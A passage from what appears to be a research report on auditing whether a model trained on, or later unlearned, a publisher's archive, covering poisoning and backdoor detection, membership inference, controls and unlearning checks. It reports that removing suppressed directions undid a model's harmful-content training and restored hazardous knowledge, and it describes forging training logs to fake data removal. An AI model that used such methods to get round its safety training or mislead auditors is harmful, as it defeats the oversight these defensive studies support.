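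*Detecting Stealthy Data Poisoning Attacks in AI Code Generators* (Improta, 2025) provides the closest evidence on ordinary data, because its planted examples had no trigger. They contained security flaws but otherwise looked like the rest of the training set. When they made up 20% of the data, the spectral method found 25% of them on the best of three models, and half of the examples it flagged were clean. On the weakest model, it found 2%. It also flagged about 10% of a dataset with nothing planted in it. With the same 20% planted, a tool that scans code for known security flaws without using the model found 62% of the planted examples, and 80% of what it flagged was planted. Attackers can also design poisoned data to leave no spectral separation from clean data.

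A more recent method, *GradSentry* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), scores each example separately instead of comparing examples with each other. It computes the gradient that the example would produce in a language model's final layer, then measures the entropy of the gradient's 16 largest singular values. Planted examples tended to have higher entropy, meaning that their gradients were spread over more directions. With 10% of the examples planted, the method found every planted example in all 16 combinations of dataset and attack. On WebQA, a set of short factual questions, between 42% and 46% of the examples it flagged were clean.

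Zhao, Xu and colleagues attribute the higher entropy to the model having to learn both the task and the trigger. Answer length may be a simpler explanation. Every planted answer had an invitation to click a link added at the end, which made it longer than the original. If the loss covers only the answer, a three-token answer gives a gradient with at most three nonzero singular values, so its entropy could be at most 40% of the maximum. Comparing planted answers with clean answers of the same length would show how much of the difference comes from the trigger.

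### Comparing successive versions of a model

A developer with a trusted model may receive an update trained on data that nobody has fully checked. *Detecting Trojaned DNNs via Spectral Regression Analysis* (Pasini, Kim and Tonella, May 2026) introduced MIST, which tests whether such an update looks normal, much as regression tests check a new version of a program. MIST's "spectrum" is a histogram of a layer's values before the nonlinear function, so it involves no eigenvalues.

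MIST first measures how much ordinary updates change the histograms. It splits the trusted training data in half, trains a model on one half and fine-tunes it on the other. It then runs clean test images through the model before and after fine-tuning and computes the distance between the two histograms for each class. Pasini and colleagues repeated this with 15 splits to estimate the average distances and how they vary together. MIST flags a new update if its distances are too far from these averages, using a threshold meant to flag one clean update in 1,000.

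The researchers tested it on four image datasets and eight kinds of backdoor.

| Situation | Updates with a backdoor that MIST missed | Clean updates wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One update | 34 of 320 (11%) | 0 of 40 |
| After one additional clean update | 23 of 320 (7%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |

Most of the missed backdoors were in models trained on CelebA, a varied collection of faces. False alarms matter more if the test is used to accuse someone. A single extra round of honest training raised the false alarm rate to 150 times the intended 0.1%, because the reference distribution no longer described a normal change. Pasini and colleagues suggest recomputing the distribution when new clean data becomes available. The clean updates used data from the same source as the original training set, so an honest update on a different kind of image might be flagged too.

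*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports even better results for language models. The method compares activations before and after fine-tuning and uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations into simpler features, to filter out changes in style. It separated contaminated updates from clean ones with an AUC of 1.000 when 1% of the fine-tuning examples were harmful. But those examples taught the model a new kind of behaviour, and a journal archive probably would not.

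### What carries over to proving use

The publisher's auditor could borrow MIST's design by fine-tuning the base model many times without the archive and checking whether the disputed update falls outside the range of the updates from those runs. But an unusual update could also come from other data or settings that the auditor left out of the controls, so the auditor could not attribute it to the archive specifically.

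Whitening is also useful, and it is easier for the auditor than for the developer because the held-out articles cannot contain planted or disputed material. If there are enough of these articles, the auditor can estimate ordinary variation directly from them.

The archive's small share of the training corpus matters less when the auditor chooses which texts to run through the model. With nearly equal numbers of archive and held-out articles, ε is close to one half and the lemma's distance falls to about 3.5σ. But training would still have to move the archive's activations that far from those of the held-out articles. If the data were normally distributed, a shift that large would let the auditor identify single articles with an AUC of about 0.99. Braun's probes detected no reliable difference in activations even for questions that a model had seen 50 times. Any strong direction separating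 the two sets would more likely reflect differences in subject or date than training.

Deliberately marked data is a much better fit, because the owner knows what to look for and doesn't have to find the direction from the spectrum. The owner may not need the spectrum at all, since the model's outputs alone can reveal the mark. In Tran and colleagues' experiments, networks whose training data included 250 planted images gave the attacker's label to at least 74% of new images with the trigger, while networks trained on clean data did so at most 8% of the time. However, the owner must mark the data before the developer collects it, so this doesn't help with an archive that is already online.

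## Ruling out other explanations

Many published tests for training data have turned out to detect some other difference between training and non-training texts, usually their age. Researchers have checked this most thoroughly for tests on single records. Spectral tests have the same weakness and a further one, because a spectrum also depends on how the developer built and trained the model.

### How often the texts explain the result

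Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, ran five membership tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters. They took members from the Pile's training split and non-members from its test split, so both groups came from the same sources and period. For the Pile as a whole, the AUCs on the largest model were between 0.51 and 0.56. Of the seven sources they tested separately, only computer code gave an AUC above 0.6. When they replaced the Wikipedia non-members with articles written at least three years after the members, the best AUC rose from 0.58 to 0.80, although the model and the type of text were the same.

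Weak tests only partly explain the low scores. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) used one of the strongest available attacks, the likelihood-ratio attack of Carlini and colleagues. On models with up to a billion parameters, the attack beat chance, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

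Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tested how well membership could be predicted without the model. They built a "blind" classifier, which used only the text, for each of eight datasets that researchers had used to evaluate membership tests. Each one beat the best published attack on its dataset. The table shows six of the eight.

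| Dataset | How members and non-members differed | Measure | Best attack | Blind classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA | Wikipedia pages from before 2017 and after 2023 | True positives at 5% false positives | 43.2% | 94.7% |
| BookMIA | Older books and books from 2023 onwards | AUC | 0.880 | 0.914 |
| Temporal preprints | Preprints from before and after July 2020 | AUC | 0.745 | 0.753 |
| Preprints one month apart | February and March 2023 | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 2.7% |
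| LAION-MI | Captions in English and captions translated into English | True positives at 1% false positives | 2.5% | 8.9% |
| Project Gutenberg | Old books added to the site before and after February 2019 | True positives at 1% false positives | 18.8% | 55.1% |

Some of the differences were trivial. Project Gutenberg had changed a web link in its prefaces from ending in ".htm" to ending in ".html". In LAION-MI, the two groups of captions matched well on average, but the translation program never produced certain characters, such as the non-breaking space. A publisher would create the same problem if it redesigned its website or changed its copyright line between the archive and the held-out articles.

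Despite these results, the attacks may still have detected some training data. The blind classifiers learned from labelled examples, which many attacks don't use, and on some datasets they beat the attacks by less than a percentage point. But when a blind classifier does as well as an attack, the attack's score is no longer evidence about the model.

### Matching members and non-members

In October 2026, Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-DETECT*, published a benchmark with much stricter matching. They used OLMo 2 because its developers have released the training data for every stage. The benchmark covers nine kinds of text, and Shi and colleagues built each part in four steps:

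1. They took candidate non-members from the same source as the training data, such as web pages that the developers' quality filter had only just rejected.
2. They discarded any candidate if at least 20% of its 13-token sequences occurred in the training data. In the texts they kept, the average was 5.3%.
3. They chose an equal number of members with nearly the same total length, matching them on vocabulary and, where possible, on quality and date. A search program swapped texts in and out until the word frequencies were close.
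4. They trained a blind classifier as a check. Its AUC was between 0.48 and 0.52 for every kind of text.

Members and non-members matched very closely. For web pages, the average quality score was 0.01811 for members and 0.01809 for non-members. For academic papers, the average dates of the two groups were a day apart.

Shi and colleagues then ran 15 attacks that need no labelled examples. The table gives their average AUC, with the best attack, Zlib, in brackets. Zlib adjusts the perplexity score for how well the text compresses. Mid-training is a later training stage that uses a smaller, more selective dataset, and post-training covers fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

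| Model size | Pretraining data | Mid-training data | Post-training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 0.54 (0.57) | 0.58 (0.67) | 0.56 (0.66) |
| 7 billion | 0.54 (0.59) | 0.61 (0.76) | 0.59 (0.66) |
| 13 billion | 0.55 (0.59) | 0.68 (0.83) | 0.58 (0.67) |
| 32 billion | 0.57 (0.61) | 0.69 (0.85) | 0.59 (0.69) |

The peak at mid-training comes from the type of data. Three sets of curated mathematics problems were far easier to detect than anything else, with an average AUC of 0.86 for the more effective attacks, compared with 0.59 for the other texts. Without those three sets, the averages for the three stages were 0.57, 0.61 and 0.55. Repetition doesn't explain the difference, because the web pages appeared nine times in training and one of the mathematics sets only 1.5 times on average. The more effective attacks averaged 0.50 on the academic papers, which a publisher's journal articles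 probably resemble more closely than they do the mathematics problems.

The benchmark may still overstate how well the attacks work. When Duan and colleagues kept only non-members that shared few phrases with the training data, the AUC of a simple loss test on biomedical papers rose from 0.51 to 0.78, because those non-members were unusual. Shi and colleagues' matching should reduce this effect. But their blind classifier counts words, so it can't detect whether a text's longer phrases are common elsewhere in the training data.

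They also made a shifted version of seven of the nine parts by choosing members at random. Every attack's AUC changed significantly on three to six of the seven, by as much as 0.42, and the changes went in both directions. On web pages about mathematics, the mismatch raised the AUC of plain perplexity by 0.29 and lowered Zlib's by 0.31. Zlib had scored 0.56 and 0.57 on the matched version for the two smaller models, so a drop of that size would put it well below chance. An auditor therefore can't allow for a mismatch by assuming it always raises the AUC.

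### Other causes of a spectral difference

Even with perfectly matched texts, two models can have different spectra for reasons unrelated to the disputed data. The table lists measured effects of this kind. Each row uses its own statistic, so effect sizes can't be compared between rows.

| What differs | Effect on the spectrum or a related measure | How to hold it fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Width | Stable rank of a random square layer rises from about 128 to 1,024 between 512 and 4,096 units | Compare matrices of the same shape |
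| Architecture | A new normalisation step raised the share of layers in the power-law range from 63.6% to 92.2% | Use the same design throughout |
| Tokenizer | Attention graphs followed how finely the text was cut more than its language | Use the same tokenizer |
| Learning rate | 17.4 points fewer matrices in the power-law range, compared with 2.7 points or less for changes to the data | Copy the whole schedule |
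| Number of steps | 0.020 on an update's stable rank, compared with 0.004 or less between three kinds of text | Match steps as well as tokens |
| Seed and data sample | About 0.001 on the same stable rank | Repeat every run |
| Duplication | 2.7 points more matrices in the power-law range | Match the number of repetitions |

Steps and tokens are hard to match at the same time. Altaf's code files were long, so matching the number of steps in the instruction runs required 2.5 to 2.7 times as much code. An auditor can avoid this by cutting all the training texts to the same length.

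Altaf found a small seed effect, but measured it only in short fine-tuning runs on two small models. Pretraining from different random weights could produce more variation. Rescaled weights are also a problem for raw singular values, and Mason-Williams and colleagues treat the failure to account for such changes as a basic flaw in judging models from their weights alone.

### When grouping reverses a correlation

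Mixing models of different designs can do more than add noise. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest*, Martin and Mahoney (2021) analysed about 150 image classifiers from a competition on predicting how well models handle new images. The organisers had grouped the models by depth, and models within a group differed mainly in training settings such as batch size and weight decay.

Among the house-number classifiers, the exponent α tended to fall as test accuracy rose within each group. When Martin and Mahoney pooled the groups, α rose with accuracy instead. The largest singular value showed the opposite pattern, rising with accuracy within groups but falling as accuracy rose across the pooled groups. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox, and it can be illustrated with six imaginary models.

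| Group | Exponent α | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Three shallow models | 2, 3, 4 | 82%, 81%, 80% |
| Three deep models | 5, 6, 7 | 92%, 91%, 90% |

Within each group, accuracy falls by one point whenever the exponent α rises by one, so the correlation is −1. Across all six models, the correlation is +0.79, mostly because the deep models have both higher exponents and higher accuracy.

Martin and Mahoney's correlations concern accuracy, but the same reversal could mislead an auditor. Suppose that training on the archive lowers stable rank by 10, from 110 to 100 in narrow models and from 810 to 800 in wide ones. The auditor compares five reference models that trained on the archive, four of them wide, with five that didn't, four of them narrow. Stable rank averages 660 in the first group and 250 in the second, so the archive seems to raise it by 410, even though it lowers it by 10 at each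 width.

Comparing only models of the same width solves this. But the auditor shouldn't group models by something that the archive changes. For example, if adding the archive lengthens training, comparing models at the same number of steps leaves out part of the archive's effect. A cleaner design replaces the archive with the same amount of other text, so the length of training is the same for every model.

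### Near-copies

The auditor also has to decide what counts as using a text. A model can reproduce a passage word for word even if that exact passage was never in its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, showed this by retraining models from scratch:

1. They trained a model with 1.6 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of web text.
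2. They gave it the first 25 tokens of each training document and recorded every case where it produced the next 25 exactly. There were 151,598.
3. They deleted all exact copies of those 50-token passages from the training data.
4. They trained a new model on what was left and repeated the test.

Liu and colleagues found that the new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted passages across the model sizes they tried. They checked a few of these at random and found near-copies of every one in the training data. When they also deleted any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage, the completion rate fell to about 1%, and much of what remained was predictable, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the design with OLMo 2 1B. Many of the memorised passages were software licences and other boilerplate, which exist in numerous slightly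 different versions.

A developer could also exploit this. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned models on up to 2,000 garbled versions of a recent text. Even when they replaced about half of the tokens in each version with random ones, a model with half a billion parameters reproduced the original word for word.

Tests based on prediction error can also miss training data that has been slightly changed. Duan and colleagues took texts that a model had trained on and replaced one token in each with a random one. At a threshold that flagged 10% of texts the model had not trained on, their reference-based test flagged fewer than 1% of the altered training texts. If the developer had trained on authors' preprints and the publisher tested the edited versions, the small differences might cause the test to miss the training.

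Preprints, quotations and pirated copies are all near-copies of material in the publisher's archive. The auditor should decide before testing whether to count them as part of the archive, because that determines which control model to build. A control that leaves out only the publisher's own files shows what those files added, which may be close to nothing if preprints of most articles remain in its training data. A control that also leaves out the near-copies shows the effect of the articles' content, but it can't show where the developer got the articles.

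### Short endings and predictable text

A model can complete some texts easily without having seen them. *How Much Is Left Matters* (Anand, November 2026) examined a common test that gives a model the first part of a benchmark problem and checks whether it produces the rest. Anand ran the test on seven open models, using MATH-500 and 60 recent competition problems, half of which were newer than all seven models.

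One version of the test counts a completion as a match if its words are close enough to the original. The models received the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem. For one Qwen2.5 model, this version flagged 31.5% of problems with at most eight words left, but only 5.5% of those with at least 25 left. Between half and three quarters of all flags came from the short endings.

Requiring an exact match helped only when enough of the problem was left for the model to complete. With 40% or 60% of the problem given, no competition problem was flagged for any model. With 80% given, 8.6% were flagged, or 6.2% if we count only the problems newer than every model. These problems often end with a request such as "Find m+n", which is easy to guess. The zero results at 40% and 60% come from only 60 problems, so a larger set might produce some false positives.

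The test also missed probable cases. Anand cites an earlier result in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B completed 54.6% of MATH-500 problems exactly. A model that DeepSeek fine-tuned from it completed only 2.6%. The later training may have removed the word-for-word recall but kept the benefit of having seen the problems, though Anand doesn't claim to have proved this.

Anand's most useful correction counts a flag only if models from other families do poorly on the same problem, which suggests that the ending wasn't easy to predict. This reduced the share of flagged problems from 22.6% to 11.4% for the larger Qwen2.5 model and from 8.0% to 1.6% for Olmo 3. The same idea works for a spectral score. If an article has an unusual effective rank in several unrelated models, the article itself is probably the cause.

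### Five controls, in order

The auditor trains a blind classifier before running anything through the disputed model. Das and colleagues trained theirs on 80% of the texts and tested it on the rest, averaging over ten splits for small datasets. The classifier should have access to dates, individual words, short phrases and formatting. The auditor should check the classifier's true positive rate at 1% false positives as well as its AUC, because a few odd texts can distinguish the groups even when their averages match. If the classifier beats chance, the auditor has to rematch the articles or stop. A chance result doesn't rule out a small mismatch, which can still bias a test that pools many records.

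The second control is a placebo dataset that the developer can't have used but that differs from the held-out articles in the same way the archive does. If the archive is older, for example, the auditor can split the held-out articles by date and treat the older half as the disputed data. A positive result on the placebo means the test responds to age.

Braun adds several checks of this kind, such as splitting the reference set at random 20 times and running the whole test on each split. The p-values should be spread evenly between 0 and 1, so about one in 20 should fall below 0.05. Braun also assigns the labels at random to expose errors in the analysis. When the data consists of questions and answers, Braun records activations before the model processes the answer. Otherwise a probe might detect that the answer is easy for the model to predict, which could also be true of questions it was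 not trained on. Running the test on data that the developer admits to having used is also useful, because a negative result means little if the test can't detect that data.

Third, the auditor repeats the measurement with different seeds, changing the sample of articles, the split and, where possible, the starting weights and data order. Measuring many matrices from one model does not replace these repeats. Altaf resampled layers to get an interval for the average stable rank, and notes that it describes variation between layers in one run, not between training runs.

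The fourth control is a set of matched models trained without the archive. If the disputed model was also trained without it and is otherwise comparable, it is as likely as any of them to have the most extreme value. With k matched models, that chance is 1/(k + 1), so the auditor needs 19 for a false positive rate of 5% and 99 for 1%. Assuming a normal distribution reduces the number needed, but a small set can still detect only large differences. At a 1% false positive rate, the disputed model would have to be 3.0 standard deviations from the average of ten matched models, or 8.0 from the average of three.

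The auditor should train some of these controls on a rival's journals instead of the archive, and others on general text. If a spectral score averages 2.0 for models trained on general text, 4.6 for those trained on the rival's journals and 5.0 for those trained on the archive, then most of the rise comes from training on journal articles of any kind, and only 0.4 is specific to the archive. The auditor would then need to check whether 0.4 is large compared with the variation between seeds.

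Finally, the auditor fixes the threshold in a written plan after running the controls and before computing the score for the disputed model. The plan should also name the statistic, the layer and the direction of the expected effect. In a model with 224 weight matrices, a 1% threshold applied to each one separately would give at least one false positive 89% of the time if the matrices were independent. Without a plan, an auditor can easily drop a failed prediction and keep the measurement that worked. Anand wrote down four predictions before the main experiment and reported that one had failed.

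### Which studies used these controls

No study in the table fully applied all five controls when testing whether a developer had used a particular dataset. Braun came closest and found no reliable signal. "Partly" means the study used a weaker form of the control, and "n/a" means the study compared no groups of text or images that a blind classifier could separate. A dash means the main result doesn't rest on that control. Studies that report only a correlation or an AUC have a dash in the last column because they set no threshold.

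| Study | Blind classifier | Placebo data | Several seeds or samples | Matched control models | Threshold or rule fixed in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eilertsen and colleagues | n/a | – | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Preen and Smith | n/a | – | – | – | – |
| Brown and colleagues | n/a | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Zou and colleagues | n/a | – | – | Yes | – |
| Noël | n/a | – | – | – | Partly |
| Altaf | n/a | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
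| Salama and colleagues | n/a | – | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Zhong and Raghunathan (topics) | – | – | – | – | – |
| Petrowitsch and colleagues | n/a | – | – | Yes | – |
| Morris and colleagues | – | Partly | – | – | – |
| Choi and colleagues | – | – | Partly | – | – |
| Ranjan and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |
| Braun | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes |
| Dai and colleagues | – | – | – | Partly | – |
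| Gwak and colleagues | – | – | – | – | – |
| Tran and colleagues | Partly | – | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Hayase and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Yes |
| Improta | Yes | Yes | – | – | – |
| Pasini and colleagues | n/a | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

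## Checking a claim that data were removed

Suppose the publisher and the developer settle, and the developer announces that it has removed the archive from its model. Both sides now agree that the original model was trained on the archive. The auditor has to find out whether the new model still depends on the archive.

### Exact removal and approximate unlearning

Exact removal means deleting the archive from the training set and training a new model from scratch on the rest. *Unlearned but Not Forgotten* notes that many researchers consider this the gold standard for privacy, but it describes an attack that extracts the removed data using token scores from the models before and after removal. Retraining does not change existing copies of the old model.

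Approximate unlearning changes the existing model instead. One common method, gradient ascent, trains the model to predict the removed text worse. Other methods fine-tune the model on the retained data, or on the removed data with random labels. *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual goal as a model statistically close to one trained only on the retained data. Retraining a large language model for comparison costs too much for most studies, so researchers usually check simpler things, such as whether accuracy has fallen on the removed text but not elsewhere.

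The two sides also need to agree on where retraining starts. If the developer used the archive only for fine-tuning, it could go back to the base model and fine-tune again without the archive. *Suppression or Deletion* reports that much of the supposedly removed information can still be restored in models retrained from a pretrained checkpoint, because they inherit useful features from pretraining. Near-copies, such as preprints of the articles, cause a similar problem if they stay in the training set.

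### The range of retrained models

As with any matched control, one retrained model is not enough, because spectra vary from one random seed to another. *POUR* (2025) notes that this randomness complicates the comparison. *AI Engram* (2026) measures how similar retrained models are to each other and treats that as a realistic upper limit for an unlearned model. A spectral check would take four steps:

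1. Train several models without the archive, changing only the random seed.
2. Choose a statistic and a layer, and compute the statistic for every retrained model on the same articles.
3. Compute it for the original model. If the result falls inside the range of the retrained models, the statistic can't detect the archive, and the auditor needs another one.
4. Compute it for the unlearned model and compare the result with the range.

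In an example with invented values, the statistic is the effective rank of one layer's activations on the archive. Ten retrained models give 41, 42, 42, 43, 43, 43, 43, 44, 44 and 45, with an average of 43 and a standard deviation of about 1.15.

| Model (invented values) | Effective rank | Standard deviations from the retrained average |
|---|---|---|
| Original, trained on the archive | 48 | +4.3 |
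| Unlearned model A | 47 | +3.5 |
| Unlearned model B | 44 | +0.9 |
| Unlearned model C | 36 | −6.1 |

Model A's value is only a fifth of the way from the original model's value to the retrained average. If the values follow a normal distribution, a retrained model would be this far from the average, in either direction, slightly less than 1% of the time. Without that assumption the evidence is much weaker, because a new retrained model has a 2 in 11 chance (18%) of falling outside the range of ten others.

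Model C is also outside the range, but on the opposite side from the original. Something changed it in a way that retraining would not, and leftover knowledge of the archive is not the obvious explanation. Model B is inside the range, as we would expect after a successful removal, but a change in the length of training can also move an effective rank by a point or two.

The check requires ten models trained without the archive, but a developer who had already trained them could release one of them instead of unlearning the data. The check makes more sense on a smaller model, where an auditor could test the developer's unlearning method before anyone relies on it for the large one.

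### Ten retrained image classifiers

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, ran this kind of check on CIFAR-10. They removed one of the ten image classes, trained ten models without it, and tested seven unlearning methods against those models.

One of their main measures was centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares two models' similarity matrices for the same inputs. It multiplies matching entries, adds up the products and divides by the product of the matrices' Frobenius norms, so it equals 1 when the matrices are proportional. CKA depends on the leading eigenvectors as well as the eigenvalues. If two similarity matrices have eigenvalues 9 and 1 with the same eigenvectors, CKA is (81 + 1)/82 = 1. If the eigenvectors of one matrix are swapped, CKA is (9 + 9)/82, or about 0.22, although the spectra are identical.

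The table shows average CKA with the ten retrained models for some of the methods.

| Model | Accuracy on the removed class | CKA, removed class | CKA, other classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Range among retrained models | | 0.777 to 0.836 | 0.914 to 0.936 |
| An eleventh retrained model | 0% | 0.800 | 0.926 |
| Original | 98.65% | 0.580 | 0.916 |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 0.897 |
| POUR-P | 0% | 0.627 | 0.915 |
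| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 0.819 |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 0.786 |

All four unlearned models had completely forgotten the class as measured by accuracy, but none had activations close to those of the retrained models. Yong and colleagues used six measures in all on the seven methods, giving 42 verdicts. Forty were outside the range and two were inconclusive.

The eleventh retrained model shows that a genuine removal can pass. It was within the range on five measures and inconclusive on the sixth. But one model isn't enough to estimate how often the check would wrongly fail a genuine removal. Removing a tenth of the training data, including every example of one label, is also a far bigger change than removing an archive from a language model's corpus. The range would have to be much narrower to detect the removal of an archive.

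The last column shows why the auditor has to test the original model first. On the other nine classes, the original scored 0.916, which is inside the range, although nobody had removed any data from it. An auditor who looked only at retained data could pass a model the developer had never changed. The choice of layer matters too. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (2026) found that early layers stayed very similar across original, retrained and unlearned models, while later layers differed more.

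### Features that appear only after retraining

*Do Unlearning Algorithms Learn the Right Features?* (Dolgova, Sanyal and Stich, 2026) shows that retraining can add directions that the original model did not have. Unlearning may therefore require more than removing the directions that the archive added.

Their theoretical example has two ways to predict a label. One is an easy shortcut that works on all the data. The other is a pattern in two further inputs, which points to the right label in the retained data and the wrong one in the data to be removed. If the data to be removed are 1% of the total but carry the pattern 99 times as strongly, the two groups cancel and a model trained on all the data learns only the shortcut. A model retrained without that 1% learns the pattern and comes to rely on it almost entirely. Fine-tuning on random labels never reaches the retrained model's balance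 between the shortcut and the pattern. Gradient ascent does, but it can take almost as long as retraining.

The example is contrived, but Dolgova and colleagues also found changes in both directions in real networks. They retrained 20 models without a fifth of the CIFAR-100 training images and produced 20 unlearned models with each of eight methods. For each group, they collected the leading principal components and recorded how strongly each component responded to every test image. They counted components with similar responses in different models as one feature. They then checked which features of the retrained group had a match in the unlearned group, and vice versa.

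None of the eight methods closely reproduced the retrained features. Some left the model near the original, while others moved it a long way without bringing it nearer to the retrained group. The researchers also ran flower photographs from another dataset through the models and measured how much of the retrained feature set was missing. The unchanged original was the closest match, scoring 0.049 on a scale where 0 means nothing is missing. The eight methods scored from 0.050 to 0.160.

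*Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* concludes that unlearning can succeed without reproducing the internal representations of a retrained model. This is reasonable if success only requires the model's current outputs to be right. Dolgova and colleagues reply with a proof that if two models give the same outputs but have different similarity matrices, a single training step on the final layer can make their outputs differ, and the total disagreement grows with the difference between the matrices. A developer who keeps updating a model would therefore have reason to care about its internal representations.

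### Traces of the unlearning procedure

An unlearned model can fall outside the retrained range because it still contains traces of the removed data, or because the unlearning procedure left traces of its own. The results for SCRUB and Amnesiac illustrate the second possibility. Both models were further from the retrained models than the original model was. Leftover traces of the data can't explain the extra distance, because the original model hadn't had any data removed.

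In *Unlearning Isn't Invisible*, Chen, Pal and colleagues (2026) looked for such traces in language models. They trained a classifier to tell an original model from an unlearned one, using either the model's text output or its activations just before the output layer. The classifier was right more than 90% of the time even when the prompts were unrelated to the removed topic, and unlearning was easier to detect in larger models.

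Chen and colleagues' spectral evidence comes from Yi-34B. They centred the table of activations, found its top right singular vector, and projected the activations of the original and unlearned models onto it. With NPO, an unlearning method that penalises the model for agreeing with the removed text, the two sets of projections were visibly shifted apart in the final layer. With RMU, which pushes activations on a removed topic towards a random target, the shift was visible in a part of layer 13 but not in the final layer.

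This would be useful if the developer claimed to have retrained from scratch. A retrained model has never been through an unlearning procedure, so a clear fingerprint of one would contradict the claim. The auditor would first have to test the same classifier on ordinary fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning also shifts activations. The fingerprint would not show that the archive was still in the model.

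The traces left by an unlearning procedure can also reveal what the developer tried to remove. Deepak et al. (2025), in *Identifying Unlearned Data in LLMs via Membership Inference Attacks*, tested four unlearning methods on 258 models and identified the removed examples with up to 99% accuracy. In a dispute over whether a developer used an archive, such a trace on the archive would suggest that the developer thought it had something to remove. It would not prove that the model had trained on the archive, because a cautious developer might suppress text that the model had never trained on.

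WeightWatch, which monitors the leading directions of a weight update, gives similar evidence when the auditor has the model from before unlearning. Zhong and Raghunathan tested it on three published models. One had unlearned facts about Harry Potter, another hazardous knowledge of biology and computer security, and the third had been trained to block harmful content. WeightWatch flagged between 36.21% and 95.42% of the cases in which a model dealt with its removed topic, with few false positives.

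The researchers then deleted the flagged directions from the activations as the model ran. This partly restored the hazardous knowledge in the second model and made the third comply with 82.08% of harmful requests. In these models, the leading directions of the update were suppressing knowledge that was still there, so a trace of the procedure led to evidence about the content itself.

### Traces of the removed data

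Xu and colleagues used principal components to distinguish suppressed knowledge from knowledge that is gone. They applied up to 100 removal requests in a row to Yi-6B, a language model, and then briefly fine-tuned it to see whether its performance would return. They called the forgetting reversible if it did, and catastrophic if the model had also lost performance on retained data.

For each layer, they measured how far the activations had moved in the plane defined by the original model's two leading principal components, then averaged the distance over all layers. The table shows gradient ascent with 100 requests at three learning rates, followed by retraining on the removed text. The original model's accuracy on that text was 78.9%.

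| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | Distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 133 | 2.1% | 105 |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three models, so an auditor who measured only accuracy might have thought they had all lost the data. The distances distinguished the models before any relearning. Relearning fully restored the knowledge where the distance was around 10. The third model never recovered, but the developer could hardly present it as a successful removal, because its accuracy on retained data also fell to zero and stayed below 2%.

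Ideally, forgetting is irreversible but not catastrophic. Xu and colleagues came closest to this with a method that updates only the most influential weights. Accuracy on the removed text fell from 78.9% to 37.8%, and recovered only to 46.9% after fine-tuning on retained data. But accuracy on retained data had dropped by almost ten points. The fine-tuning also used none of the removed text, a tenth of which was enough to restore performance in their main experiments.

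These distances are measured from the original model rather than from a retrained one. A small distance suggests that little has changed, but a large one can't show that the model now resembles what retraining would have produced. Relearning tests also need a retrained model as a control, since a model that had never seen the text would also improve after training on it.

Yong and colleagues included that control. They fine-tuned their image classifiers on five pictures from the removed class and counted the passes needed to reach 90% accuracy on it. Seven of the ten retrained models reached that accuracy, after 44 to 48 passes, while models unlearned with SSD took 25 to 35. This is better evidence that something of the removed class remained, because it compares the unlearned models with models that had never seen that class. Distance from the retrained range is a poor measure of how much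 data remains, since Amnesiac's models had activations much further from that range than SSD's but never recovered the class within the limit.

In *RULER*, Cosma and Finke (2026) found a weaker signal when they removed random records rather than whole classes, which is closer to the publisher's case. They tested four unlearning methods on ten tables of data, removing 1%, 5% or 10% of the records. For each removed record, they compared its activations in the unlearned model with those in a model retrained from the same starting weights, then subtracted the typical similarity for retained records. All four methods passed the usual output tests on average, but the removed records matched the retrained model significantly less well than retained ones in 10 of the 12 combinations of method and removal size.

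The gaps were tiny, between 0.0008 and 0.0047 on a similarity scale with a maximum of 1, and they depended on how the researchers defined "typical". With the median, a simple pooled test found a significant gap in all 12 combinations. With the mean, it found a significant gap in three of the 12, and five gaps changed sign. Cosma and Finke interpret the gaps as residual memorisation. But on average, unlearning had moved the removed records further from the retrained model than they were before, so it may have caused part of the gaps.

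Looking for the stored knowledge directly avoids some of this ambiguity. *Intrinsic Test of Unlearning Using Parametric Knowledge Traces* (Hong et al., 2025) examined vectors in a model's weights that encode particular concepts. Existing unlearning methods barely changed these vectors and mostly suppressed their use when the model ran, whereas deleting the vectors removed the knowledge. An auditor could examine the vector for a concept if it is known, but a collection of journal articles is unlikely to have such a vector.

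### Reaching the same weights with other data

Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, made a more basic objection to all comparisons of weights: different datasets can produce the same model, as in the earlier example of a linear network. If a developer could have reached its present weights without the archive, a definition of removal based only on weights would let the developer claim to have removed the archive without changing the model.

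For example, suppose a model with a single weight w predicts wx for an input x with target y. The gradient of half its squared error is (wx − y)x. When w is 1, the records x = 2, y = 1 and x = 1, y = −1 both give a gradient of 2, so with a learning rate of 0.1, either one changes w to 0.8. To hide a record, a developer could look for a substitute like this at every step where the record appeared, and then present a false training log. Thudi and colleagues call this forging. They conclude that a developer's claim can be audited only if it is about the procedure the developer followed and outsiders can inspect that procedure.

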